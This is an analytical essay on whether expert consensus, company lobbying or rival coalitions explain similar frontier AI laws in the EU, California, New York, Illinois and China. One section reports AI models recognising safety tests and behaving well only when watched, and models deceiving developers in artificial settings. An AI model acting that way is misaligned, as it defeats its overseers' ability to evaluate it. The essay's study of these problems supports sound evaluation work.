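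The report covers some open disagreements. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the findings, notes that economists differ substantially on how many jobs AI will displace in the long run. It also gives the report's judgement that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the full risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. LeCun and Yampolskiy could probably both accept that judgement, because it describes the present and they disagree mainly about the future.

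A second group of experts tried to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, which led to the joint research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Others worked for the EU's AI Office, the AI institutes of Britain, South Korea and Japan, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The writers sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and revised it over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad agreement.

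For cyberattacks, the contributors want harder tests of what models can do and tools that help defenders repair software faster. For biological weapons, they want "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect them.

People from rival companies and countries do agree here, but the choice of subject made agreement easier. Casper and colleagues exclude policy research and emphasise "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can share information with little harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. This fits Haas's view that the post-war economists could agree only away from the centre of political conflict. Competitors can agree to study how to detect a dangerous model more easily than they can agree on when a company should have to withdraw one.

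Agreement on a research priority can also mean that experts do not yet have an answer. Agreed risk thresholds, for example, recur as a priority throughout the Singapore agenda. Its contributors think companies and governments need common limits on acceptable risk, but they do not say what those limits should be.

They come closest to a shared policy aim when they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. Fines, compulsory insurance and licences would all fit that aim. The UN's scientific panel on AI has been even more cautious, and its co-chairs declined to recommend any policies in July 2026.

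### Tests, incidents, forecasts and theory

Shared standards for valid evidence would help experts settle disagreements about causes. In public health, researchers can score evidence with a formal system, GRADE, before using it to set policy. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts this with the International AI Safety Report. Its authors select sources by their own judgement of originality, impact and transparency, and do not require peer review. This flexibility lets them use recent work in a fast-moving field, but it means another group of experts could reasonably choose different sources.

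Capability tests are the most common kind of evidence about frontier models, and experts broadly agree on the tests' faults. Casper and colleagues call AI evaluation an immature field. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) stop being informative once developers learn to game them or models get nearly everything right. Scores also persistently overstate how reliably AI agents handle real work.

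Casper and colleagues cite benchmarks on which models have surpassed PhD-level experts in skills relevant to biological and chemical misuse. A sceptic could accept the scores and still doubt that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, since that also takes materials and practical skill. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task, would be better evidence on that question, but Chinese tests of whether models give forbidden answers would not settle it.

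A newer problem is that some models recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that output from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often mentioned that the model was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much less a test can reveal when models recognise it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe. If safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time, a pass reduces that chance to about 10%. Now suppose unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. They will pass 82% of the time, and a pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 46%. Two experts who agree on the result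 will therefore draw different conclusions from it if they disagree about how often models recognise tests.

Some experiments have the opposite aim of showing that a dangerous behaviour is possible. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of the field, describes how safety researchers use "existence proofs" and stress tests to make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. A single case of a model deceiving its developer in an artificial setting refutes the claim that such models never deceive, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. SB 53 reflects a similar caution by not treating deception in such settings as a critical safety incident.

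Incidents may persuade people who distrust artificial tests. Anthropic reported that attackers used one of its models to largely automate a series of cyberattacks in 2025, and Casper and colleagues also point to sharp growth in AI-generated sexual abuse material. But incidents do not show how common a harm is, because researchers rarely know how many people used a system without harm. Incidents are also much better evidence about misuse, which has happened many times, than about a catastrophic loss of control, which has not happened.

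For unprecedented risks, experts have to rely more on forecasts and theory. Yampolskiy, for example, compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that no one could keep such complex software free of errors indefinitely. This argument does not depend on any particular test, so a good test result does not refute it. LeCun can reply that the argument assumes a kind of system that nobody has built. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months and moved little closer to agreement.

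Standards for valid evidence vary with the risk. On child sexual abuse material, Casper and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. On loss of control, experts share many criticisms of the available tests but have not agreed on how to weigh a test result against a theoretical argument.

### Whether to regulate before the evidence is in

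Experts also disagree about whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. People who put the burden of proof on developers would see this as a reason to restrict the models, while people who put it on regulators would reply that failing to rule out a risk does not show that the risk exists.

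The best argument for waiting is that the tests are weak. If scores do not predict harm, a law based on them could burden safe models and miss dangerous ones, much as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047. Companies would also organise around the flawed measure, making it hard to replace. Bommasani urges policymakers to prioritise scientific consensus and rigorous evidence, which he defines as evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods. However, his remedy is for researchers to produce this consensus and evidence faster.

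Supporters of early regulation can answer that the first conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, also can't be reversed. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and supporters can argue that it may never come out unless a law makes companies disclose it, by requiring incident reports or access for outside testers.

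A simple calculation helps show what the dispute depends on. Suppose a government thinks the yearly risk of a $100 billion accident is equally likely to be 0.5% or 8%, and research will reveal the true figure within a year. A rule would halve the risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. The rule would produce a net loss of $0.75 billion a year if the risk is 0.5% and a net gain of $3 billion a year if it is 8%, an average net gain of $1.125 billion a year.

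If the government can easily repeal the rule, it should act at once, because it can expect to gain $1.125 billion in the first year and can correct a mistake afterwards. If it cannot repeal the rule, acting now is worth an average of $1.125 billion a year. Waiting gives up the first year's gain, but the government will then adopt the rule only if the risk is high, which is worth an average of $1.5 billion in each later year. Waiting is better if the rule would last more than four years. The case for waiting therefore holds only if the rule is hard to undo and better evidence is on its way.

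Evidence from 2026 has weakened the case for waiting to act on cyberattacks. According to Casper and colleagues, new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These flaws are in real programs, so the finding does not depend on how well a benchmark reflects real conditions. A sceptic could still point out that defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

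The evidence on loss of control is harder to interpret. Good test results are less reassuring if models can recognise the tests, but this does not show that the models are dangerous. It does make it doubtful that another year of testing will settle the question, unless researchers also find better methods. This strengthens the case for early regulation, particularly for rules that are easy to revise and that produce evidence themselves.

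### Building a consensus without hiding dissent

Bommasani thinks that AI researchers have no established way to reach a consensus on policy. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis of the evidence, but a synthesis can only identify agreement that already exists. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, organise the process of reaching agreement.

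In 2024, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed that the UN run a scientific process that closely involved governments, while independent scientists wrote a separate report on advanced AI. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly fill these roles. Bommasani, who drafted his proposal before the UN panel existed, worries that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment it. He also warned that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role.

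His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than by voting. When they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and they may describe rival interpretations. They also attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers.

These practices respond to a common objection, that experts can produce a consensus text by wording it vaguely enough for everyone to sign. Casper and colleagues, for instance, warn that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years" but give no probability. An expert who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 40% could both accept that wording but might recommend very different laws.

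Some disagreements may also never reach the drafting stage. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the *First Monday* special issue on AI and power. They argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. This would be a problem for NeurIPS, which depends heavily on industry funding. Bommasani acknowledges the conflict of interest but thinks the conference can manage it, as it already manages conflicts in peer review.

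Published dissents would also make it easier to trace how governments use expert advice. If a government adopted a minority view because it suited an existing policy, outsiders could see that most experts had rejected it. When a document records only the points everyone agreed on, governments with different policies can all claim that the experts support them.

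## Whether shared expertise explains the similarities

AI experts agree on enough to write long documents together, but their agreement matters for the law only if their advice reaches the people who draft it. CSIS thinks the advice did reach them in Europe and the American states. It attributes the similar rules to much the same researchers, companies and campaign groups taking part in one process after another between autumn 2023 and 2025.

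### The same experts in Brussels and Sacramento

Yoshua Bengio is the clearest example of shared expertise. He vocally supported SB 1047, and shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed it, he began chairing the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the European Code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California report. Many of the campaign groups that contributed to the Code also worked on the state bills, some with money from the same philanthropic funders.

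So the same advice probably did reach both governments, as Haas's argument requires, but its effects were uneven. The California report proposed outside evaluation of models, and Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code's drafters kept a requirement for it, with exceptions, although companies objected that this went beyond the AI Act. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after the report came out, but removed it from the final text. New York's legislators also removed theirs, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Experts with similar views were active on both sides of the Atlantic, but of these three requirements only the European one survived, in a weaker form. In 2026 Illinois enacted a binding duty that CSIS counts as third-party evaluation, but its auditors check compliance and do not have to test models.

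The timing of California's amendment suggests that the report had some effect. But an early version of New York's bill already contained a similar duty, which California's legislators could have copied. Whistleblower protection, another of the report's recommendations, survived in SB 53, but SB 1047 had included it a year earlier, so legislators did not need to get the idea from the report.

### Where the compute threshold came from

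The compute threshold is easier to trace, because the same number appears in research papers, an executive order and several laws. In July 2023, a few months before President Biden's order, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. They thought that existing models did not yet seem to have severely dangerous capabilities, but that nobody could reliably predict when a model would. They therefore argued that regulators should assume the next generation might have them, and proposed a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify that generation. They added that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and that it was not their role to decide exactly which models the rules should cover.

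It is hard to call this purely an expert proposal, because eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The acknowledgements list Bommasani, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute who has since worked at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. The paper recommended much of what safety frameworks now contain: risk assessments, outside scrutiny and standard protocols for deciding whether to release a model.

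Experts disagreed on the number. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, from October 2023, suggested starting at the compute used to train models of the day, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) estimates that training took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2. The July example was therefore about 5 times the GPT-4 figure and 26 times the Claude 2 figure.

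Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26. Companies training a model above that level had to notify the government beforehand, explain how they protected the model's weights and report the results of adversarial tests. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), a repost of a press summary, RAND researchers were "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. RAND had taken more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a co-founder of Facebook. This evidence is second-hand and concerns the requirements as a whole, so it does not show who chose the number. The link to the July paper is also circumstantial, because it rests on the same figure appearing in both documents a few months apart.

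The best explanation of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations came after the figure was chosen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that probably no existing model exceeded that figure, so the order covered only models beyond the current frontier, whose capabilities are hardest to predict. A regulator who chooses that level should believe that no current model has worrying capabilities. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the figure arbitrary.

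The order had a second threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data (Clark 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). This threshold had less evidence behind it. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that little research existed on how biological models improve with compute, and that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold could cover a large number of developers. CSIS records no such threshold in the later state bills. Its absence would fit the view that well-supported ideas spread more easily, although legislators may just have wanted a simpler law.

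In December 2023, about six weeks after the order, the EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25. CSIS says they used the American figure as a benchmark but cites no document for this. Even if they did, they set their threshold a tenth as high. The lower threshold covered GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which was at roughly twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the American one.

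The difference seems to come from policy. The AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so its threshold had to include some that were already on the market. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a choice between missing risky models and burdening the developers of harmless ones. The science of 2023 could not settle how much of either to accept. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) complained that even 10^25 was too high, because it would cover only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini, and one or two others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the EU combined its lower threshold with more extensive requirements.

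California's SB 1047 adopted the American compute threshold of 10^26 and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, defends the threshold as a way to exclude models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the bill, says that by "general consensus" compute is the best measure available. But Sara Hooker of Cohere wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. The July 2023 paper, which Hooker wrote with 23 others, warned that being an author did not imply endorsing every claim in it.

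Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, take a position between these two. They treat the threshold as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, and accept that it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Pistillo and Van Arsdale worked at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which later advised the experts writing the California report to combine compute thresholds with other tools and have a capable body update the thresholds regularly.

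SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025, although the original reason for the number had weakened by then. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year (an invented rate). An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2025, so a legislature that wanted to cover the same abilities would have lowered the threshold. There are also reasons to raise it, such as better defences or evidence that large models are safer than people feared, but it would be something of a coincidence if they exactly offset the reasons to lower it. It seems more likely that legislators kept the number because it was familiar.

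President Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold that the order had made prominent outlasted it. That July, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the threshold as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". Most of that status came from governments using the threshold, and it went further than the evidence supported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the American and European thresholds still depend on unverified technical assumptions and companies' self-reported figures.

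The compute threshold is good evidence that experts gave governments a method. The EU and the United States both used training compute, which many experts accepted as a first filter, but they set the threshold at different levels, and experts did not agree on what the level should be. Haas's account would predict this pattern. American states' use of the same number looks more like copying.

### Chinese scientists and the safety institutes

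China has no frontier AI law to compare with California's, but ideas about AI safety from abroad helped produce a new institution there, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, examines the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

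A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 leading Chinese academics signed international statements about these risks, including a one-sentence warning about human extinction, and China took part in the Bletchley summit. Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes there, and some Chinese experts began to want one for China.

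The Chinese experts were well placed to influence policy. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and contributed to the International AI Safety Report. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a national institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Several groups then appeared to compete to become the institute, but no single group was chosen, and existing organisations were eventually brought together in an association.

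This is close to the process Haas described, but CnAISDA is a fairly weak institution. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own budget or dedicated staff, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Britain's institute, by comparison, had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

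China's version of safety frameworks is also voluntary. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments organised by a national industry alliance, which Singer and colleagues see as a domestic version of the Seoul pledge. Later in 2025, official guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee covered loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. This order of events is consistent with experts influencing how the government describes the risks, but the government has not gone on to impose binding duties on frontier developers.

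Safety institutes give experts the kind of official position that Haas thought would make their influence last. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are well suited to writing common standards because they have technical staff and international contacts, and can bring people together in their own countries. In August 2024, however, their involvement in standards was "fairly limited so far". The main international standards bodies also typically revise a standard only every five years.

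The institutes cannot explain the earliest similarities. Britain and the United States announced theirs a few days after Biden's order set its threshold, and the EU agreed on its own threshold a month later. Having an institute also doesn't seem to lead to binding rules. Britain and Japan both had one by August 2024 and still place no binding safety duties on frontier developers, while New York and Illinois have passed laws without one.

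By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had AI safety institutes, but the institutes' purposes had begun to diverge. When France and India announced theirs that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Some governments were copying the institution without sharing the concern that led to the first ones.

In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) is more pessimistic about expert influence. The abstract, which gives the argument but not the evidence, describes case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish finds that the AI safety community had many attributes of an epistemic community but achieved no lasting influence in either country, because its aims conflicted with great-power competition. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but deregulation followed. Beijing supported ethical principles and gave some of the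 experts institutional roles, but its policies put ideological conformity and national security first.

The argument fits Haas's view that experts' influence depends on the behavior of powerful states. But the period it covers ends before SB 53, the European Code and CnAISDA, and it focuses on two national governments, while most American frontier law has come from US states. Three state statutes now include a threshold that researchers proposed in 2023, so experts have had some lasting effect. Competition between great powers also cannot fully explain missing rules, since Britain has no frontier law either.

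### The pull of the EU market

The EU may have made other governments' rules more like its own without any help from experts. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It has a legal form, in which other governments use an EU law as a template, and a commercial form, in which companies follow EU standards everywhere because separate products for Europe would cost too much. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the EU's data protection law as the best-known digital example. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide.

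The legal form of this explanation does not fit frontier AI very well. If California had used the AI Act as its template, one would expect SB 53 to set a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations and mention fundamental rights, but it does neither. CSIS also rejects this explanation, arguing that Biden's order was influential before the Act was finished.

The commercial form is more plausible. A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, so a risk assessment written for Europe can be used elsewhere at little extra cost. A company that already has to do the work for the EU also has less reason to oppose a similar requirement in California. But companies pledged at Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, more than a year before the European Code appeared. They may have been anticipating the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. To find out whether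 they were, a researcher would need internal records showing why each company adopted its framework.

Crum expects the AI Act to have a more limited effect. When governments face the same uncertainty and none sets the rules for the others, they may watch one another's experiments and copy selectively. They may converge on policies that work, or stay different if their circumstances differ. Crum calls this "experimentalist governance" and thinks it suits AI better than it suits data protection, because the risks of AI are less familiar and much of the Act remains open-ended. Crum based this forecast on the nature of AI and the text of the Act, and considered it too early to test the forecast empirically.

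### Common problems and copied laws

Governments might also adopt similar rules because they face the same problem. The second Trump administration offers a fairly good test, because it had rejected Biden's approach. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported in May that the team was close to adopting many of Biden's policies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) linked the change to new models that could find security flaws, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

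The same president was in office throughout, so a change in the technology is a better explanation than a change of party. Experts may still have had influence, because officials needed someone to explain what Mythos could do, and Haas expected a crisis to make officials seek such advice. The administration also had earlier work to build on. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, published well before Mythos, called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, and the administration had kept the government's testing centre under a new name. A government that had never had such a centre would provide a clearer test.

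Copying is the best-documented cause of similarities among American state laws. Illinois and New York took much of their wording from California, and CSIS reports that key state legislators coordinated their work. California's SB 53 has no comparable overlap in wording with the AI Act.

Copying explains how a provision spread, but legislators still had to choose which law to copy. They may have trusted the experts behind California's version, or they may have responded to companies that wanted one set of rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is direct evidence of such pressure from a company. It asks Congress to use the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation of a federal law that would replace state rules on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". But OpenAI published it in June 2026, after California and New York had passed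 their laws, so it cannot explain why those two laws are alike.

### Telling experts and companies apart

Company influence is the most serious rival explanation to shared expertise, because a few companies dominate the frontier industry. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that lobbied in nearly every process CSIS examined. According to CSIS, the bills that went furthest beyond industry practice failed, while more modest bills that mirrored that practice became law. CSIS also cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that the companies' published frameworks aligned substantially with the European Code.

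That alignment may have arisen because the Code's drafters wrote down what companies already did, or because companies had earlier adopted practices that researchers recommended. The July 2023 paper's author list shows that some of those researchers worked for the companies at the time. Comparing the finished texts cannot establish whether the companies' practices or the researchers' recommendations came first.

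Measures that both groups supported also do not help distinguish between the explanations. If a law would include a safety framework 90% of the time whether experts or companies had shaped it, finding one does not change the odds between the two explanations. Suppose instead that a law would require outside evaluation 60% of the time under expert influence and 20% of the time under company influence. Finding the requirement then triples the odds in favour of experts (60 to 20), and finding it missing doubles the odds in favour of companies (80 to 40). On these invented figures, the outcomes in California and New York point towards companies. The European outcome points towards experts, though less strongly than the calculation suggests because the drafters added exceptions.

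Another disagreement concerned how long the government could review a model before release under Trump's executive order of June 2026. According to The Record, an earlier version allowed 90 days, and industry leaders were reportedly pressing for 14. The final order allows 30, which is 79% of the way from 90 to 14. Companies may have caused the change, but the administration had also scrapped the earlier version amid disagreement among its own officials.

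Some results fit neither explanation. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, and Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as a serious option, but neither the EU nor any American state adopted licensing. Company preferences also change, sometimes after the law does. In 2025 California and New York dropped outside evaluation amid industry opposition, yet OpenAI's 2026 proposal supports yearly independent audits. A company's present support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company shaped it.

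Better evidence would come from dated records of what each expert and company wanted before legislators acted. A researcher could compare their submissions with each draft of the law, look for measures the two groups disagreed on, and ask the drafters why they changed the text. The evidence for expert influence would be stronger if several governments adopted a measure that companies had opposed from the start, or changed a rule soon after new evidence appeared while the companies' position stayed the same.

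Nobody appears to have done this for the EU and California together. CSIS comes closest. It followed provisions through several drafts and noted where industry objected, but it did not match particular submissions to particular changes. Singer and colleagues interviewed participants in China, which had no frontier law to explain. For the compute threshold, the most useful evidence would be the EU negotiators' papers from November and December 2023, which might show whether they started from the American number and who persuaded them to lower it.

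## Whether rival coalitions explain the differences

Experts may have given the EU and the United States a common way to identify frontier models, but the two still disagree about which harms the law should cover and how strict it should be. According to the coalition account, they disagree because different alliances won in each place. To support this, researchers would need to show that rival coalitions exist in AI policy, that different ones prevailed in different jurisdictions, and that their beliefs shaped the rules. There is some evidence of rival groups, but much less evidence that they explain the rules.

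### Coalitions in Washington and Brussels

A paper presented at an international relations conference in Bologna in August 2025 applied the Advocacy Coalition Framework to US policy under President Biden. It describes a coalition of "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and a coalition of "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. After coding each side's beliefs, resources and strategies, the researchers concluded that the first coalition had successfully pushed for limited regulation. The abstract doesn't give the evidence for this conclusion. The lack of a binding federal law is weak evidence of that coalition's success by itself, because Congress passes few laws on any contested subject. Biden's 2023 executive order required some developers to report their test results to the government, so the stricter side had at least some success.

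In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) looked for coalitions in the EU. In 2020 the European Commission consulted the public on a White Paper, an early policy document that led to the AI Act. Lake collected 440 position papers from the consultation and dropped 114 that were too short or not in English. Lake used keyword rules to assign each sentence in the remaining 326 to a theme, such as fundamental rights or competitiveness, and then sorted the papers into six groups with similar themes.

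The largest group concentrated on technical governance, such as standards and certification, and included companies, universities, campaign groups and public authorities. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of a group concerned with workable, proportionate rules. A group concerned with rights was 43.5% non-governmental organisations (NGOs), but also included some businesses. The other three groups focused on innovation, medical safety or a mixture of themes. An organisation's type was therefore only a rough guide to its position, as the coalition framework would predict.

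These groups may not be coalitions, because Lake did not measure whether their members worked together. The sorting method also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Lake's checks did not identify one natural number of groups.

Lake then compared each group's themes with those of the White Paper and the final Act. Every group's themes overlapped less with the Act than with the White Paper. The overlap fell least for the technical governance group and most for the industry and innovation groups, with the rights group in between. Lake does not claim that any group caused the outcome, and suggests that EU law acts as a filter. A binding law must specify who has to do what and who enforces it, so demands already expressed in those terms are more likely to survive, whoever makes them. If this is right, the form of EU law explains part of the result that a coalition theorist might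 attribute to one side winning.

However, the coding makes the result less convincing. One rule treats the word "regulation" as a sign of interest in governance. The AI Act, an EU regulation, repeatedly refers to itself as "this Regulation", so it would score highly on governance almost regardless of its content unless the full set of rules excludes that phrase. Another rule coded a mention of the Catalan Competition Authority as a deep core belief about markets because the name contains the word "competition". Lake also says that about 9% of sentences expressed a belief, but an appendix implies that roughly half the sentences in a typical paper matched a rule.

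Political scientists analysed 505 replies from organisations in the EU to a questionnaire in the same consultation, and found a clearer divide between businesses and everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses' estimated average concern about AI was 3.92, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for NGOs. Businesses rated the importance of various mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, at 4.18 on average, and NGOs at 4.72. Even businesses thought binding requirements were important, so the two sides differed only in degree. This is compatible with Lake's findings, since businesses can be less worried on average and still belong to several groups.

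Both analyses describe opinion in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The debate then was mostly about uses of AI such as hiring and facial recognition, and the EU added its rules on general-purpose models later. Each of the three studies also covers a single jurisdiction, so they can show that people disagreed in Washington or Brussels, but not that a different side won in each.

### The fight over SB 1047

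California's SB 1047 is a better case, because it concerned frontier models and leading AI researchers publicly took opposite sides. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to assess each model before releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The state's attorney general could have sued them for damages.

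Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. So did Anthropic, cautiously, after legislators had accepted some of the changes it suggested. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several tech industry associations opposed it. So did Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on deep learning. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organisations and people opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it.

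The two sides relied on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic cited its own work with specialists in biodefence and cybersecurity, which it said showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. Bengio argued that some harms from openly published models would be irreversible, so it made sense to act before they happened. He called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation".

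Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, thought the science of AI safety was too underdeveloped to support such requirements. She wanted legislators to focus on harms that were already demonstrable, such as discrimination and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Bengio thought that legislators who waited for that kind of proof might act too late.

Li objected mainly to the bill's effects. She argued that programmers would not build on an open model if its developer might have to shut it down, and that university research would suffer. A person could accept everything Bengio said about the risk and still agree with her. Similarly, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks the bill covered because they were matters of national security.

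Kohler identifies three questions that divided the two sides: whether frontier models might cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. Only the first is mainly scientific, so although prominent experts disagreed about the policy, only some of them seem to have done so because they interpreted the evidence of danger differently.

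Commercial interests do not fully explain the sides either. Anthropic supported a bill that would have regulated it, while OpenAI, in much the same business, opposed the bill. This suggests beliefs mattered, although Anthropic may also have expected stricter rules to suit a company with a reputation for caution. Among the experts who opposed the bill, LeCun worked for a company that opposed it, and Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up. To tell belief from interest, a researcher would need to know what each person thought before they had a stake in the outcome.

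The framework also requires members of a coalition to coordinate, and a list of supporters does not show whether they did. Some campaigners who wanted strict rules complained that amendments had weakened the bill too much. Legislators had dropped a proposed oversight body and replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". At least on the side that favoured regulation, people with similar aims disagreed about what compromise to accept.

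### Whether different groups cite different evidence

Some broader evidence suggests that groups with different interests cite different kinds of sources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about possible AI rules that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies. Comments from universities and civil society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

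The groups did not seem to differ much over what kind of research was acceptable. Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in this share between types of commenter. Businesses may therefore use less research but hold it to a similar standard.

But the comments are not sorted by the policy each one supported, so this analysis would not show whether campaigners for and against strict rules cited different papers. Tran and colleagues mention a study by Furnas and colleagues that made the more relevant comparison, though not about AI. It examined the research cited by US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party, and found that both sides cited only 5% of the papers. That fits the coalition account well. Something similar may happen in AI policy, but nobody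 seems to have checked.

### From the veto to SB 53

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite its many opponents, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He warned that the bill could give the public false comfort and objected that it did not account for how people used a model. He said it would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

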